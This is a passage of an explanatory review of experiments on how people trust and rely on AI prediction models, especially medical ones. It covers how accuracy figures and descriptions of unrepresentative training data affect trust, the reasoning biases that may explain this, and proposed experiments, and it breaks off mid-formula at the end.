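| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | 0.1 | 0.7 |

High performance increased trust about six times as much as external validation did. In a separate experiment where participants rated labels one at a time, high performance raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 48%, while external validation had no detectable effect on trust or intention to use the device.

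These figures depend partly on the study's design, so they don't give a fixed ranking of what patients care about. The effect of performance depends on how far apart the researchers set "high" and "low", and some rows compare two versions of a fact while others compare including a fact with leaving it out. The instructions also said that the patient's own health care provider had recommended the device. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this recommendation and phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may have reassured participants that someone had already checked the basics.

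The sample was also well educated: 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. Performance raised trust by 22.0 points among participants with high health literacy and 11.1 points among those with low literacy, so the effect may be smaller in the general public.

The participants gave much more weight to a model's score than to the kind of test behind it, so external validation had only a small effect on their judgments. This matters when the training data is unrepresentative, because an internal test set usually has the same skew.

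### Relying too little on an accurate model

People can also rely too little on an accurate model. In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants who knew that the model was 87% accurate would have got 87% of the reviews right by always copying it. They overrode it often enough that they scored only 74.6%.

A person should override a model only if they are good at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right in 75% of cases, calculates the combined accuracy of person and AI as

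combined accuracy = 0.75x + 0.25y,

where x is the share of correct advice that the person follows and y is the share of incorrect advice that they override. Someone who always follows the advice has x = 1 and y = 0, and so scores 75%. To do better, they must override incorrect advice at more than three times the rate at which they override correct advice. Participants fell short of this, because their overrides were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. The different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice.

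The required ratio rises with accuracy, to nine to one for a model that is 90% accurate. The model described earlier was right for 90% of men and 70% of women, so overriding it would be worthwhile for men only if the doctor met the nine-to-one ratio, but for women a ratio of just over two to one would be enough. A doctor who knew only the overall accuracy of 88.8% would use a ratio of about eight to one for everyone, and would probably follow the model too often for women.

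One possible reason for under-reliance is that people do not understand what an accuracy percentage means. He et al. tested this in two studies of loan predictions, with 281 and 248 participants, by explaining the AI's stated accuracy with analogies. The explanations did not lead to more appropriate reliance, even for people who were weak with numbers. He et al. think it more likely that people overestimate their own skill at the task, but they leave that for further study.

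Low reliance can be reasonable, though. The participants in these experiments had little reason to doubt that the stated accuracy applied to them. A woman who knows that a model was trained almost entirely on data from men does have a reason to doubt it, and she may be right to follow the model less than its stated accuracy suggests.

### When trust and reliance diverge

Accuracy figures usually affected trust and reliance in the same direction. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, stated and observed accuracy affected both how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it.

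Other information affected what people said more than what they did. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, people whose model later scored 55% thought its predictions 7.2 points more likely to be correct when its reported confidence in them was high, but they did not reliably follow it more. This may be because people switch to a model's prediction only when their belief that it is correct passes some threshold. If someone needs to be 70% sure before switching, a rise from 55% to 62% will not change their answer. The analogies He and colleagues used had a limited effect on trust ratings and none on reliance.

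Among participants in Lu and Yin's work who knew that the model's accuracy was 80%, those whose confident judgements it had matched still rated it as more competent and reliable than the others did, but they followed it no more often. Lu and Yin suggest that when a model disagrees with someone and still scores well, the person starts to doubt their own judgement and relies on the model more.

The smartwatch experiments measured only preferences, ratings and intentions, since nobody used the device. The 16.6-point effect of high performance is therefore evidence about trust, and patients might respond differently if a real watch alerted them to an irregular heartbeat.

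## Do people mark a model down when its training data is unrepresentative?

A model's stated accuracy usually changes how much people trust and follow it. Fewer experiments have also told people about the model's training data. In these experiments, people tended to give a model credit for good or representative data, but they seldom marked it down for unrepresentative data unless they also saw it fail for one group. Most of the researchers measured trust in the model as a whole rather than how well people thought it worked for particular groups, such as women or Black patients.

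### Training sets of white and Black faces

The most direct evidence comes from three online experiments with a total of 769 people, reported by Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*. Participants used a prototype AI system that recognises emotions from photographs of faces, and saw examples of the happy and unhappy faces in its training data. Penn State's news release about the work, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, describes two kinds of skew.

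In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. A model trained on such data may treat race as a sign of emotion and classify a Black person's neutral or happy face as sad. This can happen even if the training set has as many Black faces as white ones, so counting the members of each group would not reveal the problem. In the second experiment, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. A model trained on those faces could not learn what happy and sad Black faces look like.

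White people made up most of the sample in those two experiments. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five training sets:

- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- white faces only
- Black faces only
- faces of both races, with no link between race and emotion.

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most people said they noticed no bias. The make-up of the training set had little effect on their answers, but the system's performance had a large effect. When participants saw it classify white people's expressions well and Black people's badly, they began to call it biased. Chen told Penn State that people who see biased performance ignore the training data and judge by the results.

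Black participants in the third experiment were more likely than white participants to see bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were all Black. Seeing their group represent something negative made them suspicious, while merely belonging to a group that the training set left out does not seem to have been enough. A woman who learns that a medical model's training set was 94% male belongs to a group that the data mostly leaves out but doesn't portray badly.

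This does not show that people disregard skewed data when they know about it, for two reasons. First, participants had to spot the skew themselves in a set of pictures, and many probably never did, whereas someone who reads "94% of the patients were men" is told about it. Second, the question was about how the system treated people. Participants who had seen only training images had not seen it treat anyone, so they could have noticed the skew and still answered that there was no sign of unequal treatment.

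Earlier work is divided on whether people notice unrepresentative training data. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) cites a study in which users could not tell racially balanced training data from imbalanced data and thought both equally biased. It also cites research by Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt, who found that showing people the demographics of a training set could help them identify bias.

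### Signs of good data

Chen and Sundar tested the opposite case, showing participants signs that the training data was good. They told 430 people, about 80% of them white, that an AI system had learned to read emotions from nearly 10,000 photographs labelled by volunteers. Each participant then saw a sample of the labelled faces. Half the participants saw only correct labels, while the others saw samples in which half the labels were wrong. Those who saw only correct labels rated the training data about three points more credible on a seven-point scale.

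Next, one group of participants saw the system classify four new faces, two white and two Black, all correctly. A second group saw it get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong. A third group saw no results. Cognitive trust is belief in the system's competence and reliability, rated here from 1 to 7. The table shows the level the researchers' analysis predicts for people who found the training data more or less credible.

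| Results the participant saw | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Right for white and Black faces | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Right for white faces, wrong for Black faces | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Among people who saw no results, trust was more than two points higher when they found the data highly credible. Among those who saw the system make two mistakes on Black faces, the credibility of the data made almost no difference. Some of this may have had nothing to do with race, because the system that failed on Black faces was right only half the time overall, while the other system was right every time. Participants did see the system that got every Black face wrong as more racially biased, but their average rating was 4.07 out of 7, close to the middle of the scale.

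Correct labels also had some effect on trust after people saw the system make mistakes. Chen and Sundar asked participants how willing they would be to act on the system's judgements. They call this behavioural trust, though it is a questionnaire answer and not a measure of reliance. Among people who had watched a volunteer label the data, correct labels raised this willingness by an estimated 2.32 points if they saw no results and 1.39 points if they saw the system fail on Black faces. Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have seen two errors as a one-time mistake.

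A training set made up entirely of white men can have perfect labels and still be unrepresentative. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) more directly addresses who is in the data. In that experiment, with 597 participants, signs of racial diversity among either the training faces or the people who labelled them led participants to expect a fairer system and to trust it more. The researchers attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people take diverse data as a sign of a fair system.

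### Choosing an AI to diagnose a rash

In the largest study of the question, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) described the make-up of the training set in words. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a clinic where an AI would make a first diagnosis from a photograph. Each respondent saw six pairs of such visits, chose one visit from each pair, and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5.

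The visits differed at random in six features, including what respondents were told about the AI's training data. They were told that the AI had learned from a representative US population, that it had learned from a "disproportionately white, male, and wealthy dataset", or that no information was available. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that a respondent would choose a visit.

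| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information | 11.9 |
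| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |
| Mostly white, male and wealthy training data | No information | No significant difference |

Hearing that the data was skewed did not significantly lower trust either. Bracic and colleagues used a very strict threshold for significance, so they could have missed a drop of a point or two, but not a large one.

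Respondents did care about the training data. They preferred representative data to no information by about 12 points and treated skewed data much like no information, so they must have preferred representative data to skewed data by roughly 12 points too. That effect is nearly as large as the 13.4 points added by moving from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist. If the effects add up, people would choose a specialist-level AI with representative data somewhat more often than a better-than-specialist AI with skewed data.

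Respondents did not rate the AI lower when they were told its training data was skewed than when they were told nothing about the data. They may have assumed that an AI with undescribed data had learned from much the same people, in which case the warning told them little. Or they may have treated "representative" as a sign of quality and ignored the details of the skew. The results fit both explanations, and to tell them apart the researchers would have had to ask respondents what they assumed about the undescribed data. The difference matters in practice because people are already wary of a model whose developers don't describe its training data under the first explanation, but not under the second.

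The published results also do not show how the two kinds of information combine. Each figure in the table is an average over all the other features, and Bracic and colleagues report no estimate of whether skewed data matters less when the AI is better than a specialist. Someone who hears that a model performed well despite an unrepresentative training set has both kinds of information. The performance levels were also general, so no respondent learned whether "better than a specialist" held for patients like them.

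The researchers found no significant differences in the weight women and men gave to any of the features, though women trusted visits involving AI less overall. The study is a weak test of whether women react more strongly than men to a mostly male dataset, because the warning mentioned race, sex and wealth together. Skin colour also matters more than sex in reading a photograph of a rash, and the researchers note that diagnostic accuracy in dermatology differs between skin tones.

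When respondents explained their first choice in their own words, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance, 22.7% the presence of a clinician, and about 13% the quality of the data. So a minority thought about the data without being asked to, although a description of it was on the screen. Patients at a real clinic would rarely see such a description.

### When bad systems also score well

Economists argue that if sellers can prove at no cost that a product is good, those with good products will do so, and buyers can assume the worst about the rest. In practice, sellers often publish flattering figures and leave out others. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built an experimental market for AI systems in which a high accuracy score could hide poor training data.

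Participants made 30 decisions: ten about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems had high accuracy scores and high-quality data, and they were right 90% of the time. Bad systems had low-quality data and were right 15% of the time. A third of the bad systems had accuracy scores about as high as those of the good systems, and the rest had visibly lower scores.

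How much a high score is worth then depends on how many systems are bad. If λ is the share of bad systems and β is the share of bad systems that score high, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | high score) = (1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λβ).

Here β is 1/3. If three of the ten systems are bad, all seven good systems and one bad one score high, so a high-scoring system has a 7/8, or 87.5%, chance of being good. The table shows the same calculation for the three markets in the experiment. Its last column shows how often a high-scoring system would be right on average, given the 90% and 15% above.

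| Bad systems out of ten | Good systems with a high score | Bad systems with a high score | Chance that a high scorer is good | Average accuracy of high scorers in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 65% |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 34% |

The same score of about 90% therefore corresponds to very different levels of reliability. Erlei and colleagues expected, based on earlier studies, that people working alone would get about 55% right. A person with that accuracy should use a high-scoring system in the first two markets but ignore any system in the third.

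The calculation is simpler with odds. A high score triples the odds that a system is good, because good systems are three times as likely as bad ones to get one. If six in ten systems are bad, the odds rise from 4:6 to 12:6, or 2:1. How much a score should change someone's opinion of a system depends on how well the test exposes bad systems. If the test patients have the same skew as the training set, a model that fails for the missing group can score as high as one that works for everyone. Then β is close to 1, and the score is almost no help in telling the two kinds of model apart.

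Erlei and colleagues put 300 people into six groups of 50. In each of the three markets, one group saw only the systems' names and another also saw their accuracy scores. Nobody told participants how many systems were bad, but those who saw the scores could have worked it out. For example, if six of the ten systems scored low, nine were bad, because two-thirds of bad systems score low.

Seeing the scores made no detectable difference to how often people used an AI. Across both groups, participants handed over about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were bad and 33% when nine were bad, so they cut back, but too little. People who saw the scores did choose better systems. They got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten than people without scores when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, they did not do detectably better, and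 people still handed over about a third of their decisions even though the high-scoring systems were usually wrong too.

Another 30 people faced the market with nine bad systems and saw both the accuracy score and whether the data quality was high or low. They could identify the one good system every time, and they almost never chose a bad one. However, they let a system that was right 90% of the time make only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI.

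People can therefore use information about training data well, but the conditions here were much easier than in the experiments with faces. A tutorial explained what data quality meant, the label was simply "high" or "low", participants earned money for correct answers, and they found out after each decision whether it was right. The system labelled "low" also did much worse than a coin toss. Real training data is rarely so clearly good or bad, and a patient has to work out whether its faults affect people like them.

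### Following a model after hearing about its data

Information about training data can even make people follow a model more. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. For some questions, participants saw a real model's recommendation, and half of these recommendations were wrong. For some of these questions, they could also watch short videos about the training data, the model's design, its accuracy on that type of image and the details of its prediction. For others, they had to watch all four videos.

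Participants who had to watch the videos followed the recommendations about crowds 8 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. For animals the difference was 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The videos did not help people reject wrong recommendations. Without help, participants answered about 72% of the crowd questions correctly, and with a wrong recommendation their accuracy was 36 points lower.

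Suresh and colleagues also analyzed each video separately. People who had watched the one about training data agreed more often with wrong recommendations, at least when neither the image nor the prediction looked odd. Some of them had chosen to watch it and others had been required to, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who chooses to watch. Comparing groups who had to watch the videos with groups who could not is more reliable, but it cannot separate the effect of the training data video from that of the other three.

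The crowd model's training data was unrepresentative of some of the images. The model was trained on one collection of photographs, and participants used it on four, including pictures of squares in Venice and of streets in Shanghai. Its accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% across these sets. The performance videos stated its accuracy on the relevant set, but participants' trust in the model on each set did not correlate with that stated accuracy. This suggests that publishing subgroup performance may not be enough to make people adjust their trust, although a 21-point range over a few sets of images is not a strong test.

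Other research has studied what people do when a model is used on unfamiliar data, which *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes as common in practice. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examined people's reliance on a model under covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) examined how people and AI perform together on unfamiliar cases. Both papers concern decisions made with a model's help, not beliefs about which patients it suits.

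Skewed training data can also mislead people who are not thinking about the data, through the model's predictions. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), 46 participants classified three diseases with help from an AI. For part of the experiment, the AI was one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and for the rest it was one trained on unequal numbers. The unequal training set made participants worse at judging when to rely on the AI. It and base rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common a disease is, also made each other worse. The imbalance in this experiment was between diseases, not between groups of patients.

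### General trust and reliability for a group

These experiments differ in what they measured, and only some of the measures have to do with particular groups of people.

| Study | What people learned about the training data | What the researchers measured | Does it concern a particular group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Jang and Sundar | Race of the faces, from pictures | Whether the system treats racial groups equally | Yes, by comparing groups |
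| Chen and Sundar | Accuracy of the labels | Trust and willingness to follow the system | No, apart from a check on perceived racial bias |
| *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* | Racial diversity of the faces or labellers | Expected fairness and trust | Partly, through expected fairness |
| Bracic and colleagues | Written description of the people in the data | Choice of visit and trust in the diagnosis | Indirectly, since respondents imagined their own diagnosis |
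| Erlei and colleagues | High or low data quality | How often people used an AI, and which one | No |
| Suresh and colleagues | Video about the dataset | Agreement with recommendations | No |

The difference matters because general trust can stay the same while beliefs about a group change. In the earlier example, the model is right for 90% of men and 70% of women. A man who learns that its training set was 94% male might reasonably keep trusting it for himself but start to doubt it for his wife. If a researcher asks only how much he trusts the model, his answer may not change, and he would seem to have ignored the training data even though he understood it well.

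A better question would be, "For how many of 100 women would this model be right, and for how many of 100 men?" Researchers could give two groups of people the same overall accuracy figure, show only one group the make-up of the training set, and ask both this question. None of the studies in the table did this. Chen, Jang and Sundar came closest, but they measured whether people believed a system treats races unequally, not how many errors people expected for each race.

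The rash experiment offers some evidence on this question because each respondent was choosing for themselves. The average for the mostly white, male and wealthy dataset was not noticeably below the figure for no information. Most respondents were women, so the average should have been lower if people expected the dataset to cause errors for everyone else and those outside that description avoided the AI. But respondents may have expected the same errors from an AI with no information about its data, so the result does not show that they thought the AI trained on the unrepresentative dataset was equally reliable for everyone.

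### Clinicians and a score based on veterans

Some clinicians connect the make-up of a training set to a particular group. Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians for *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*. The interviews were about the VOCAL-Penn score, which estimates the risk of death and of worsening liver disease after surgery in people with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). Its developers built the score using the records of US veterans. More than 15,000 people use it each year, and major medical societies include it in their guidelines.

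Some of the clinicians worried about how well the score applied to women. One pointed out that veterans are mostly men, so "there's underrepresentation of women in the data", and said that any validation with more information on women would be helpful. This is a sensible response to a skewed training set because the clinician wanted to test whether the score works for women, rather than dismissing it or assuming it was wrong for them.

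Other clinicians had different reasons to trust the score. One said that many staff accepted it once they understood how many patients' data had gone into it. Those patients were veterans, and most were men, however many there were. Another clinician became more confident in the score after seeing that researchers had tested it in other health systems. That is better evidence, though an overall result from those systems would not show how well the score works for women. The patients in the smartwatch experiments gave external validation much less weight than this clinician did.

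The interviewees were mostly liver specialists at academic hospitals, who probably know more than most doctors about where such scores come from. The interviewers asked scripted questions about the score's performance and patients' needs, which may have led some clinicians to the subject. Khan and colleagues did not ask them to rank their concerns, so the interviews cannot show whether the shortage of women made anyone rely on the score less.

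## Why might people discount what they are told about the training data?

In the experiments on faces and rashes, people seldom rated an AI lower because its training data was skewed, although they preferred one trained on representative data. Psychologists have studied several habits of reasoning that could produce this pattern, mostly in settings such as surgery, gambling and number puzzles. People may also have good reasons for giving the training data little weight. Measuring only how much people trust a model doesn't show whether they have a good reason or are making a mistake.

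### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

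Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that the outcome should not count, but it biased their ratings too. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, who each read only one version. A successful outcome raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

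Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments more closely resembles the choice of whether to rely on a model. They asked 111 students whether they would let a fellow student make choices for them. The fellow student had already drawn one card from an ordinary deck, half red and half black, and one from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black. Each red card won both students $20.

When the fellow student started with the mystery deck and drew a winning red card, it made sense to stay with that deck, because the card suggested that it contained more red than black. After a black card, it made sense to switch. The fellow student switched either way, so the second choice was better after a loss. But after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let this student choose and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

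For a prediction model, the decision is the developers' choice of training data and the outcome is the test score. Someone with outcome bias would think better of the dataset itself after hearing a good score, and might see a dataset of 94% men as a sensible choice. Saying "the data was poor, but the model works" is not outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey designed their cases so that the outcome told participants nothing new about the decision. They accept that an outcome is fair evidence when the judge knows less than the decision-maker, as patients nearly always do. Patients do not know how the developers selected or adjusted their data, and a score from 3,000 test patients is much better evidence than the result of one operation. A good score could therefore reasonably improve someone's opinion of the dataset somewhat. The experiments on AI described earlier were not designed to measure this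 change, so outcome bias remains an explanation carried over from research on medicine and gambling.

### Insensitivity to sample bias

In 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett had people read a vivid account of one person on welfare. They told some readers that this person was typical of welfare recipients and others that the person was not. According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, the story made attitudes to welfare less favourable in both cases. In a second experiment, people watched an interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. Their opinion of guards in general shifted to match the guard they saw, even when they had heard that he was unusual.

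A patient who hears a model's score also generalises from a sample, in this case the test set. If the test patients were 94% male, a patient who is insensitive to sample bias would still take the score as a fair guide to how well the model works for everyone. A patient who is told only that the training set was mostly male can infer that the test set may have been too, but only if they know that developers often split one dataset into training and test sets. Many people may not know this, so they could miss the problem even if they are sensitive to sample bias. Insensitivity to sample bias may also be weaker for test scores, because a percentage is much less vivid than a story about one person.

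Other research suggests that people do pay attention to how a sample was selected, at least when they can see the process. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, conclude that people are more likely to reason statistically when the sampling process and the role of chance are clear. Lawson (2009) found that people generalised a property very narrowly when a researcher had picked animals because they had it, and more widely when the researcher had picked animals of a certain kind and then discovered the property. In *Censor Detection*, participants reconstructing a population from a possibly biased sample filled in missing values where the sample was sparse or did not fit the shape they expected.

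People may find a sample's size easier to take into account than its make-up. In a preliminary study for *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, 42 participants thought that a study's results would apply more widely if it included more people. This fits the clinician's remark that colleagues accepted the surgical risk score for cirrhosis once they understood how many patients it was based on. Expertise may not protect people much from overgeneralising. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, argue that scientists, too, often generalise from their samples automatically and without enough evidence.

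### Selection neglect

People who show selection neglect treat the data in front of them as if it were all the data. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) demonstrates this most clearly. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

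In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so a good guess for each was 70. That made the best estimate of the overall average (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each hidden one, and their median answer was 110. The median among the 74 people who had to work out the hidden numbers was 120.

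That median combines people who reasoned in different ways. Enke classified 224 people across three versions of the task. About a third reasoned roughly correctly, 51 averaged only the numbers they could see, and the rest fitted neither description. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help. Briefly reminding participants to think about the numbers they could not see cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many could make the correction but had not thought of it. Neglect increased when the arithmetic was harder, even though the hidden numbers were no harder to work out.

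Enke connects these results to a theory by the psychologists Klaus Fiedler and Peter Juslin that people are "naive intuitive statisticians", who summarise the data they see fairly well but assume that it is an unbiased sample. In an experiment published in 2000, Fiedler and colleagues had participants draw cards recording women's mammogram results and whether they had breast cancer. Cancer was rare in the full set, but people who picked from separate piles of women with and without cancer drew a much higher share of cancer cases. They then overestimated how likely cancer was after a positive mammogram, because they assumed cancer was as common in the full set as in the cards they had picked.

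The experiments with faces indirectly support selection neglect as an explanation. Black participants often noticed bias when all the unhappy faces were Black, but seldom when Black faces were missing, perhaps because the missing group never came to mind. However, most participants also overlooked the link between race and emotion when faces of both races were on the screen, and selection neglect does not explain that.

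Reading that 94% of the training patients were men in effect reminds people that few were women. It doesn't tell them how accurate the model is for women, and a reader who sees only "89% accurate" may not think to ask. Enke's results on harder arithmetic suggest that this is more likely when the reader has a lot else to consider, and respondents in the rash experiment compared two visits on six features at once.

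### Evaluability

An attribute is easy to evaluate if people can tell how good a value is without comparing it with another. In 1996, the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

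People may discount a description of the training data because it is harder to evaluate than an accuracy figure. An accuracy of 89% looks easy to evaluate because the scale runs from 0 to 100, but most people do not know what share of women is normal in medical records or how much a shortage matters. If this is why they discount the description, it should have little effect when they see one model and more when they compare two.

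Some results on AI fit this prediction, although the studies were not designed to test it. In the smartwatch study, external validation raised trust slightly when patients compared two labels, but not detectably when they rated labels one at a time. This difference may mean little, because an effect that small is easy to miss. In the market for AI systems, participants who saw data quality labelled simply as "high" or "low" almost never chose a bad system.

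Other results fit this explanation less well. People followed the hotel review model more when told it was 50% accurate than when given no figure, so even a percentage can be hard to judge. The phrase "disproportionately white, male, and wealthy" may be easy to judge without a comparison because it sounds like a defect, yet respondents in the rash experiment treated it much like no information.

### Reasons that are not mistakes

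A good score can justifiably outweigh the training data when the test patients are a random sample of the target population, though a careful person would still suspect that more of the errors involve women. If people reasoned this way, they would care a lot about where the test patients came from. The small effect of external validation in the smartwatch study is evidence that they don't, though many participants may not have known what the term meant. In the rash experiment, every visit came with a statement of how well the AI performed, and people still preferred representative training data to no information. Most of them therefore probably did not think the AI's performance made the training data irrelevant, and they had no reason to, since nobody had told them who was in the test.

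People may also assume that experts have dealt with the problem. Developers can give underrepresented patients more weight, and a patient might assume they did, or that a regulator would have stopped them otherwise. A company that openly reports a shortage of women in its training data may even seem to have the problem under control. This assumption is only partly reasonable, because weighting cannot supply data from patients who were never included.

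People may discount what they are told about the training data because they assume someone has checked the model, but the evidence for this is indirect. The smartwatch study suggested that a doctor's recommendation had reassured participants that someone had checked the basics. In the rash experiment, regulatory approval also made people more willing to choose an AI, but the published figures do not show whether it made them worry less about skewed data.

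### The belief that machines are neutral

S. Shyam Sundar, the senior researcher on the experiments with faces, told Penn State that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't". A model can be wrong for three in ten women without having any attitude towards them, but someone might assume that a computer treats everyone equally because it has no prejudices.

This belief would explain why most participants saw no sign of unequal treatment, but those experiments compared versions of an AI with one another. To show that people give machines special credit, researchers also need to compare machines with humans. The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues did this for hiring and found that discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. That supports the idea that people judge machines differently, but outrage concerns blame, and a person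 can excuse a model while expecting it to make more mistakes about women.

The preference for representative data is also evidence against a belief in complete neutrality. If people thought that machines treat everyone equally regardless of the data they were trained on, a representative dataset should not have made the AI that examined rashes more attractive.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

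To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could tell participants that a model was right for 89% of its test patients and that 94% of its training patients were men. They would then ask participants to estimate the model's accuracy separately for men and for women, and to judge how suitable the training data was for building a model for everyone. The table lists one change to this experiment for each explanation.

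| Explanation | What the researchers vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias | Whether people see a good score, a poor score or no score | People rate the dataset itself as more suitable after a good score |
| Insensitivity to sample bias | Whether the test patients were 94% male or half women | The estimate for women is the same in both cases |
| Selection neglect | Whether a reminder points out that the accuracy for women is missing | The reminder lowers the estimate for women |
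| Evaluability | Whether people see one model or two side by side | The dataset affects estimates mainly when people compare two models |
| The score settles the matter | Whether the test patients came from the training hospital or the target population | The estimate for women is lower only when they came from the training hospital |
| Experts corrected the skew | Whether people read that the developers made no adjustment | This statement lowers the estimate for women |
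| Machine neutrality | Whether a model or a doctor learned from the same records | People mark down the doctor more than the model |

Changing the source of the test patients is especially useful because it shows whether people discount the training data for a good reason or by mistake. Someone who thinks a good test result is enough to show that the model is reliable should lose confidence on learning that the test patients came from the training hospital, where nearly all of them were men, but someone who ignores sample bias should stay just as confident. The researchers would need to describe the patients in plain words, since participants may not understand a label such as "external validation".

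Researchers could also vary whether the score comes before or after the dataset description. Two pieces of evidence should lead to the same conclusion in either order, so if the description matters less after a good score, people are not simply weighing the evidence. Finding no order effect would not rule out outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's participants read about each decision before its outcome, and the outcome still affected their ratings.

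Researchers need the group that sees no score as a baseline to tell whether a good score improves people's opinion of the dataset, a poor score damages it, or both. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues added a version without an outcome to a study of parents' decisions for this reason. Researchers would still have to separate bias from a fair inference about how the developers worked. One way is to describe the developers' methods fully and make clear that the score is mostly luck because it comes from a handful of test patients.

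Some of the other changes could give misleading results. A reminder about missing figures may lead participants to guess that the researchers want a lower answer, so another group should be reminded of something irrelevant, such as the hospital's missing postal address. Telling participants that the developers made no adjustment may make the developers sound careless in general. If so, their estimate for men would also fall, whereas a belief that experts had corrected the skew should mainly affect their estimate for women. A doctor also knows things about women that are not in the records, so people might mark the doctor down less than the model even if they believe that machines are neutral.

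These experiments would need many participants. Each group would need about 390 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Two groups of about 30 would usually be enough if the effect were as large as the 0.77 standard deviations in Aiyer and colleagues' replication.

Researchers should also report the spread of individual answers. If a warning about the dataset lowers the average estimate for women by five points, everyone may have lowered their estimate slightly, or a quarter of participants may have lowered theirs by 20 points while the rest ignored the warning. Enke's results make the second possibility plausible, and the people who ignored the warning could have had different reasons.

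## How does a shortage of data on a group lead to worse predictions for it?

A training set that is 94% male can cause extra errors for women in at least five ways, and collecting more data on women would fix only some of them.

### Too few examples

A model's parameters are estimates, and estimates from few patients are imprecise. If only 15 women in the training set had a certain symptom, two or three unusual cases among them can noticeably change the symptom's weight in the model, so a different 15 women would have led to a different weight.

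Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe how a group's error falls as data accumulates. Their scaling law for a group g is

error for g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ.

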